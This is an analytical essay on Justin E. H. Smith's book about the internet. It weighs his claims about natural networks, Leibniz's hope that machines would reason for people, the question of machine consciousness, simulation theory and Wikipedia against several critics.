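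In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage adapted the punched cards of Jacquard's loom for his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that he never finished. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an Italian scientist's article on the engine from French and added long notes explaining its importance. She compared the engine's algebraic patterns to the flowers and leaves that the loom wove, and she foresaw uses beyond those Babbage intended.

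Eby complains that Smith presents this standard history of computing as a discovery. If so, Smith deserves less credit for originality, but the link is more reliable because it is well established.

Other links between weaving and computing are looser. McAleer cites the scholar Ellen Harlizius-Klück, who argues that weaving was a binary art from the start and that Jacquard therefore automated a code weavers had used for millennia. He also mentions the computer memory of the first Apollo missions, which textile mills in Massachusetts wove out of wire. A wire through a magnetic bead stood for 1 and a wire around it for 0. Both comparisons are apt, but neither shows that the designers of modern computers got their ideas from weavers.

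The larger problem is that Smith's thesis is about communication at a distance, while the loom, his best-documented ancestor of the internet, belongs to the history of machines that follow instructions. Jacquard's cards are an ancestor of the programmable computer, but a loom doesn't send messages, so it has little connection to whales beyond the word "web". The internet's ability to carry messages owes more to the telegraph and the telephone.

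### Porter, Eby and Kriss

Porter, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, accepts that the urge to tweet may be natural but denies that the ability is. Whales click and spiders spin with parts of their own bodies, while people tweet with phones. This objection applies to the outgrowth claim but not to the shared-drive claim. Smith could reply that a bird's nest isn't part of the bird either, yet nobody calls nests unnatural. Porter's objection would be harder to answer if it were about who makes the device. A spider spins its own web, but a person tweeting depends on companies that designed the phone and the feed for their own purposes, including revenue.

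Eby objects that Smith uses the word "network" so broadly that it covers any cause and effect, or any communication. This seriously weakens the resemblance claim, because a male moth following a female's scent has little structurally in common with computers exchanging packets, except that something gets from one place to another. The objection barely affects the shared-drive claim, which would be just as plausible if Smith never used the word.

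He also thinks Smith makes the internet look inevitable. Smith invites this reading by calling it "ecologically unsurprising and predictable", and in 2015 he had gone further and called it "human destiny". Yet Smith also hopes that learning the history will help people stop technology from controlling their lives, which assumes that things can go differently. The two positions are compatible if human nature made some kind of long-distance communication likely but left open which kind. But then the thesis predicts the telephone just as well as it predicts Twitter, and ecology can't explain why people took up these particular services. Eby attributes that to shrinking leisure time, the decline of libraries and the weakening of churches and trade unions.

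The essayist Sam Kriss reviewed the book for the magazine Damage in April 2022. In an extract on the P2P Foundation's page *Historical Prototypes for the Internet*, he calls Smith's argument fascinating and tempting, but his own view is darker. In a passage that Fea (2022) reprints in *The internet is demonic*, he writes that people think they use the internet to speak to each other, but really "we are the ones being spoken through". His examples are teenagers on TikTok, who share one tone of voice, and British people who have started saying "y'all". He argues that because every platform counts likes and shares, users end up saying whatever gets rewarded. Kriss compares this to demonic possession, though The Bulwark's *The Internet of (Demonic) Things* notes that he says the theory is "probably" a joke.

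The shared slang is weak evidence that the internet differs from natural networks, because sperm whales also learn the click patterns of their own clan. The scores are stronger evidence, because whales don't receive a numerical rating of their clicks.

Smith largely agrees with Kriss on this point. He told Crockett that Twitter is a "debate-themed video game" and that people there almost never really converse. This is a problem for his thesis, since he uses "the internet" mainly to mean social media. If users are chasing points instead of talking to each other, social media is the part of the internet that least resembles whales keeping in touch, and a video call to a grandmother fits his thesis much better.

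### How an old network can do new harm

In his first chapter, Smith calls the present upheaval a revolution at least as massive as the agricultural and industrial ones, but in the second he writes that "there are no firsts". If the internet continues much older natural networks, he needs to explain how its harms can be new.

Smith answers that the drive to communicate is old but the business model is new, and these claims are compatible. Farmers catch moths by baiting traps with synthetic female scent, and explaining why a moth dies requires both the male's ancient sense of smell and the recent invention of the trap. Eby is therefore too severe when he says that the long history does nothing to explain the present trouble, because an old need for company could explain why online platforms attract people so effectively. It can't explain why companies began exploiting that need, and for that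 Smith relies entirely on the economics of attention extraction.

His answer also requires him to give up the contrast he drew in the 2015 essay between the internet and the clock. On the view he reports there, clocks created hours and minutes, whereas he compared the internet to an aqueduct because it only channels human desire and aggression that already exist. By 2022 he was complaining about platforms that turn work, friendship and argument into points. A like is a new unit, much as the minute once was, and people now arrange their behaviour around it.

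The business model may not account for all the harm either. Kriss says the pressure on what people write is "a pure function of the connectivity of the internet itself", which no change of policy could remove. He is wrong about likes, since a platform could stop displaying them. But he also describes a group of bestselling authors who attacked a student online in 2019 for not liking their books. Thousands joined in, and then the crowd turned on the authors and rejected their apologies. Likes may have encouraged this, but it also required a huge number of strangers who could all reach the same person at once. A network without advertising could also connect people in this way, so the technology itself is partly responsible for the harm.

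Advertising also does not explain why so much of life runs through a single device, which is one of the new problems Smith lists. Someone who paid a subscription for every app would still have their bank, employer and friends on the same phone.

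## Leibniz's hope that machines would reason for us, and what remains of it

Leibniz hoped that machines would settle people's quarrels. Smith's second main claim is that this hope guided the internet's early years, and that the age of social media has nearly ended it.

### How a quarrel was to become a calculation

Leibniz's plan depended more on language than on machinery. He wanted a formal language that would express every term of ordinary speech exactly, so that a mistake in reasoning would be as plain as a mistake in addition. Smith took the title of his introduction from a passage in which Leibniz says that two philosophers who disagree will then have no more need to argue than two accountants. They can pick up their pens, sit down at an abacus and say *calculemus*, "let us calculate". Smith explains that the abacus stands for any tool that helps process the language, and that Leibniz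 thought pen and paper would also do.

In 1679 Leibniz tried out a way of reasoning with ordinary numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", traditionally defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6. To test whether all humans are animals, one divides 6 by 2. There is no remainder, so the statement is true.

A machine can do that division without understanding what an animal is or having a preference about the answer. Smith told Crockett that Leibniz expected machines to improve on human reasoning partly because they "aren't swayed by the passions". In Leibniz's vision, two empires about to go to war could enter their positions into a machine and learn which was right.

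But suppose one empire claims a province under a treaty and the other claims it by inheritance. A machine could check whether each claim follows from its premises, but it could determine whether treaties outrank inheritance only if the empires had already agreed on a rule. That agreement would itself remove much of their dispute. The sum with the 6 has the same limitation, because the answer depends on a definition that somebody chose beforehand.

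Leibniz wanted machines to do the long division, but not everything, so that people could think about morality and metaphysics. He thought it unworthy of excellent people "to lose hours like slaves in the labor of calculation", a line Kriss quotes in his review, which the P2P Foundation excerpted.

This seems to contradict the example of the empires, since who should rule a province is a moral question. A passage of the book that Marco copied out suggests how to reconcile the two. Machines would do the mathematics and analyse the arguments, while people would contemplate ideas and build new arguments from the results. A machine could usefully show an emperor that his conclusion doesn't follow, but it couldn't guarantee peace, because people would still have to decide what makes a claim just.

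Smith fears that people have since reversed Leibniz's division of labour, and now treat the routine operations that machines perform as the highest form of intellectual work and try to think that way themselves.

### The calculator, binary and the living mirror

Smith told Crockett that by the mid-1670s Leibniz had a working prototype of his reckoning engine, a calculator driven by gears and wheels, and also knew that zeros and ones could encode all information. Together these let him imagine a machine that could process concepts as well as numbers.

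Strickland and Lewis (2022) report in *Leibniz on Binary* that Leibniz was planning an arithmetical instrument by 1670. Blaise Pascal's machine of the 1640s could add and subtract, and Leibniz wanted one that could also multiply and divide. The version he demonstrated at the Royal Society in London in 1673 was imperfect. He announced in July 1674, and again in 1695, that he had completed the machine, but in the last year of his life he was still sending instructions for repairs and blaming the craftsman. After the only surviving version turned up in 1879, the engineer Arthur Burkhardt tried to make it work, failed, and concluded that it had probably never worked. Calling it a "working prototype" is therefore generous. Porter goes too far the other way when he lists it among Leibniz's "never-realized machines", since craftsmen built three versions during Leibniz's lifetime.

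Binary came later than Smith's remark implies. Strickland and Lewis include one set of mathematical notes from October 1674, but the papers devoted to binary cluster around March 1679. One of them concerns a binary calculating machine, which supports Smith's view that Leibniz connected the two inventions. But the calculator he had built worked in decimal. Smith's book dates the start of Leibniz's hope to about 1678, which fits these papers better than the mid-1670s date in the interview.

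Smith also overstates the role of binary when he writes that it allows any proposition to become a string of zeros and ones. Binary is a way of writing numbers. Somebody must first turn the proposition into numbers, as Leibniz did with his rational animal, and the arithmetic then works equally well in decimal. The hard part was creating the formal language, which Leibniz never finished.

Leibniz matters to Smith for his metaphysics too. The book opens with a passage from Leibniz, who says that every simple substance (something without parts, such as a soul) has relations that express all the others, so that each is "a perpetual living mirror of the universe". McAleer reads this as an account of a networked world. Smith takes from the passage the idea that a change in one thing can instantly change everything else, however far away, and he told Crockett that the internet confirms this old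 picture of the world.

The comparison of the internet to Leibniz's universe leaves out his claim that substances never send each other anything. He wrote that they have no windows, and that God made them so that their states would always agree, like two clocks that keep the same time without being connected. His universe is an odd model for the internet, because a network works by carrying signals and his theory explains how everything could correspond without them.

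### Did the hope die in 2011?

Smith gives two dates for the end of the hope. In the introduction, he says it lasted from about 1678 to about 2011, and in the interview, from the mid-1670s to "precisely the mid-2010s". His examples suggest why the dates differ. When the Arab Spring began, he and many others welcomed it as the start of a more democratic age brought about by social media. By 2016, he was watching social media help an internet troll become president.

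Eby objects to what he calls Smith's precise birth and death dates for this hope. He lists writers who doubted throughout that period that modern technology would improve human life, among them Oswald Spengler, Martin Heidegger, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, and later computer critics such as Neil Postman and Clifford Stoll. He complains that Smith acknowledges this tradition but insists on his dates anyway.

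Eby presents the dates as firmer than Smith does. Smith introduces them with "say" and "about", and writes only that Leibniz's spirit has fallen into "existential peril". He even suggests that Leibniz may represent the best hope for the internet's future. A hope can also last for centuries while many people reject it, as a religion can.

Still, Smith himself names a critic more damaging than anyone on Eby's list. In the early 1960s Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about machines that learn. He thought that even teaching one to play chess might give it more responsibility than it could handle in matters of war and peace. Leibniz had proposed delegating decisions to machines, and Wiener saw the danger in this fifty years before Smith's end date. So enthusiasts such as Smith lost faith in the 2010s, but good reasons for doubt had existed for decades.

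A more serious difficulty is that social media never tried Leibniz's method. Facebook's software chose posts that would keep users looking, and did not ask those who quarrelled to put their positions into a formal language. Smith calls social media "engines of perpetual disagreement" that sharpen opposing views and prevent people from finding common ground, which is almost the reverse of *calculemus*. He could answer that people did let machines make some decisions for them, such as what to read next, but a machine that picks whatever holds someone's attention isn't reasoning on that person's behalf. Its failure to bring peace is therefore little evidence of what a machine that did reason for people would achieve.

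Smith lists several hopes that Leibniz combined, and they have fared very differently. Leibniz thought that people could formalise language and that machines could process it. Every programming language is an example, and mathematicians can now write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check it. He also expected people to work together on a public compendium of all knowledge, which Smith thinks they have largely done. But his belief that all this would bring lasting peace has proved wrong.

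### Why a machine that reckons might not think

The book's third chapter distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning means carrying out operations on symbols. Judgment also requires that the thinker care whether the symbols are true to the world, which is why one section is called "They don't give a damn". Smith allows that reckoning might cross over into judgment if it keeps getting faster and smoother, but he thinks this mere possibility is a poor basis for predicting "strong AI", meaning machines that match or surpass human judgment.

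Smith compares such predictions to the legend of the Brazen Head, a metal head that the thirteenth-century English friar Roger Bacon supposedly built, perhaps with the Devil's help, and that could answer any yes-or-no question. He writes that nobody can explain what laws of nature would make a program conscious, just as nobody could have explained how the head worked.

Smith makes a similar point with a stove in an earlier essay, *You Are Not An Algorithm* (2021). Seventeenth-century inventors built stoves that regulated their own temperature, and some people took them as models of the living body. Smith says that concluding we are algorithms because algorithms imitate some human reasoning is like concluding we are stoves because both we and the stove keep a constant temperature. The analogy counts against the claim that people are computers. It doesn't show that computers can't think, because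 two different kinds of thing may share an ability, as the stove and the body share the ability to stay warm.

For that stronger conclusion Smith turns to Leibniz's mill argument. Porter reports that Smith considers it enough to discredit the view of the brain as a mere mechanism. It goes like this:

1. Suppose there were a machine built so that it could think, feel and perceive.
2. Imagine it enlarged, with the same proportions, until a visitor could walk around inside it as one walks into a mill.
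3. The visitor would find only parts pushing against other parts.
4. Nothing among those parts would explain a perception.
5. So perception must belong to a simple substance and not to a machine.

The standard reply is that perception may belong to the organisation of the whole. A visitor walking through an enlarged version of Leibniz's own calculator would see drums and gears turning but no sum, yet the machine could add. A defender of Leibniz can answer that understanding how the gears fit together explains why the machine adds, whereas even complete knowledge of a brain's wiring seems to leave open why any of it should feel like something.

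That answer is persuasive, but it applies to brains as much as to computers. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells and chemicals, yet people perceive things. Leibniz could accept this because he believed in souls that have no parts. If there are no such souls, the argument shows that we can't yet explain perception by looking at mechanisms, but it doesn't show which mechanisms perceive. Smith makes a stronger case when he says only that we have no evidence that consciousness generally appears when computing power increases.

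The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Smith thanks for comments on drafts of the book, has since surveyed the dispute in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). He writes that many leading experts see a substantial probability that AI will be conscious in the near term, while others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, think conscious AI is far off, if possible at all. Schwitzgebel finds it implausible that the first group has overlooked an easy argument. They are unlikely to have missed the mill argument, which is about three hundred years old and well known to philosophers of mind.

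Smith has said less about how this applies to language models. In a later newsletter essay, *Cull the Robo-Dogs, Cherish the Dirt-Clods*, Smith, writing as Smith-Ruiu, calls his conversations with GPT-4, the model behind Microsoft's Bing, "vain and maddening". Several readers had urged him to treat such models as if they might be truly rational. He means rationality in the old sense, a faculty that lifts human beings partly out of the animal realm and lets them share in the divine. No test of what a model can do could settle whether it has this faculty.

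The Hinternet's *we all work for the same boss now* (2025) is more concerned with power than with consciousness. Smith writes that his 2022 book is "already entirely irrelevant" to understanding the present, and that people should neither smash reckoning engines nor worship them. He compares the current upheaval to the arrival of printing, which brought democracy and the modern novel along with centuries of war. His verdict on the book is too harsh, since its account of what Leibniz believed doesn't depend on anything that has happened since 2022. But machines have become much better at work that looks like judgment, which makes Smith's treatment of strong AI as a fantasy much less convincing.

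### The universe as a video game

Smith directs much of the same chapter against people who believe the universe is a computer simulation, including Elon Musk, who took up the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if civilisations like ours eventually run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, and the simulated people are conscious, simulated minds will far outnumber all others. Anyone with experiences like ours should then think they are very likely simulated. So either almost all such civilisations die out before they can run these simulations, or almost none choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

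In *We Are Not Living in a 'Video Game Simulation'*, Smith attacks the assumption that simulated people could be conscious. He argues that since nobody knows how brains produce consciousness, nobody can know that better video games will produce it. This is his best objection, but he is wrong to call the premise "unexamined", because Bostrom states it as an assumption and points to other philosophers' arguments for it.

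Smith also argues that evolution doesn't aim at toolmakers. He imagines electric eels that have a rich culture, including eel Mozarts admired for how they control their currents, but never build anything. This doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which concerns civilisations that already resemble ours and doesn't depend on how often technology arises across the universe.

Smith's remaining objection is historical. He says it would be a remarkable coincidence if reality resembled a technology that Musk first encountered as a boy in an amusement arcade. In the book, he compares simulation theorists to medieval theologians who described ranks of angels above the visible world and gained prestige from their secret knowledge. That may explain why simulation theory appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but the idea could still be true despite its embarrassing origins. Bostrom is also less of a believer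 than Smith's comparison suggests. Harris notes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at about 20 per cent.

### Manuscripts, tweets and Wikipedia

Smith is sceptical about artificial minds, but he doesn't think life online is unreal. The philosopher of science Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. Smith asks whether we see through the internet, and answers "At least as much as we do through a microscope". He told Crockett that a historian who opens a scan of a manuscript by the seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne on the French national library's website is doing archival research, not simulating it. A NASA employee could drive to a hilltop observatory to look at its screens or log in and see them from home, and Smith sees no reason why only the visit should count as observing the universe.

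Smith's main exception is social media. He calls Twitter a "debate-themed video game" that is related to debate as Grand Theft Auto is to stealing cars, with likes as points. He says much the same of academic websites that show young scholars how highly their papers rank.

Hacking's reasons for trusting microscopes help explain what Smith means. Instruments built on different physical principles show the same structures, and biologists can act on what they see, for instance by injecting a cell under the lens. A historian can similarly check a scan against another copy or the original. A Twitter user who sees the likes on a post climb has no comparable way to tell whether it persuaded anyone.

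Even so, Smith's own examples show that activity can't be classed as real or simulated by the website it happens on. The book lists promises and threats made on Facebook or Twitter among the things that bring about "real transformations in the world". His introduction describes people who lose their jobs after an online mob finds them. By contrast, nobody loses a car when someone plays Grand Theft Auto. Awarding points doesn't make an argument unreal either, since debating societies do it too. The arguments on Twitter are often real but poor, and they have real consequences. Calling them a "simulation" makes them sound more harmless than Smith believes they are.

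The archive also has limits. A scan may not show a watermark or a faint erasure, so a scholar who needs those has to travel to see the original. Smith accepts a similar point about books, which he says sometimes supplement something the reader could also study up close. His distinction works better for particular activities than for whole sites, because whether someone is really doing research or debating depends on what they are trying to find out and whether they could discover that they were wrong.

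By that standard Wikipedia does well, and Smith treats it as the closest thing to Leibniz's hope. Strickland and Lewis mention that Leibniz drew up plans for a universal encyclopedia containing everything known. Smith compares Wikipedia to the book wheel designed by the Renaissance military engineer Agostino Ramelli. The design resembled a water wheel with a shelf for an open book in place of each paddle, so that a seated reader could turn from one volume to the next. Hyperlinks let readers do the same with an "infinite" number of pages.

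The wheel also makes it easy to leave a book unfinished. Smith describes reading about the milk that pigeons produce for their young, following a link to a fish that feeds its young in a similar way, and stopping himself before going on to the Milky Way. No company was earning advertising money from those clicks, but he was still moving quickly from one thing to the next, which he complains about elsewhere. He values the result anyway, because he is convinced that he now knows vastly more than he did twenty years earlier, when he would have wondered what a quasar was and let the question drop.

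Eby complains that Smith treats it as self-evident why Twitter and not Wikipedia became the model for social media, though Smith does partly explain it. He says Wikipedia has minimal rules about who can change what, and experienced editors can undo bad edits, so vandals and conspiracy theorists have a harder time there than in a comment thread. He credits most of Wikipedia's success to a fairly small group of well-meaning editors.

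When two Wikipedia editors disagree about an article, they argue, cite sources and sometimes ask others to decide, much as philosophers did before Leibniz. They don't settle the dispute by calculation, which is what Leibniz proposed. Software stores the pages, follows the links and catches some of the cruder vandalism. That leaves the editors free to work out what is true and worth including, which is close to the division of labour that Leibniz wanted.
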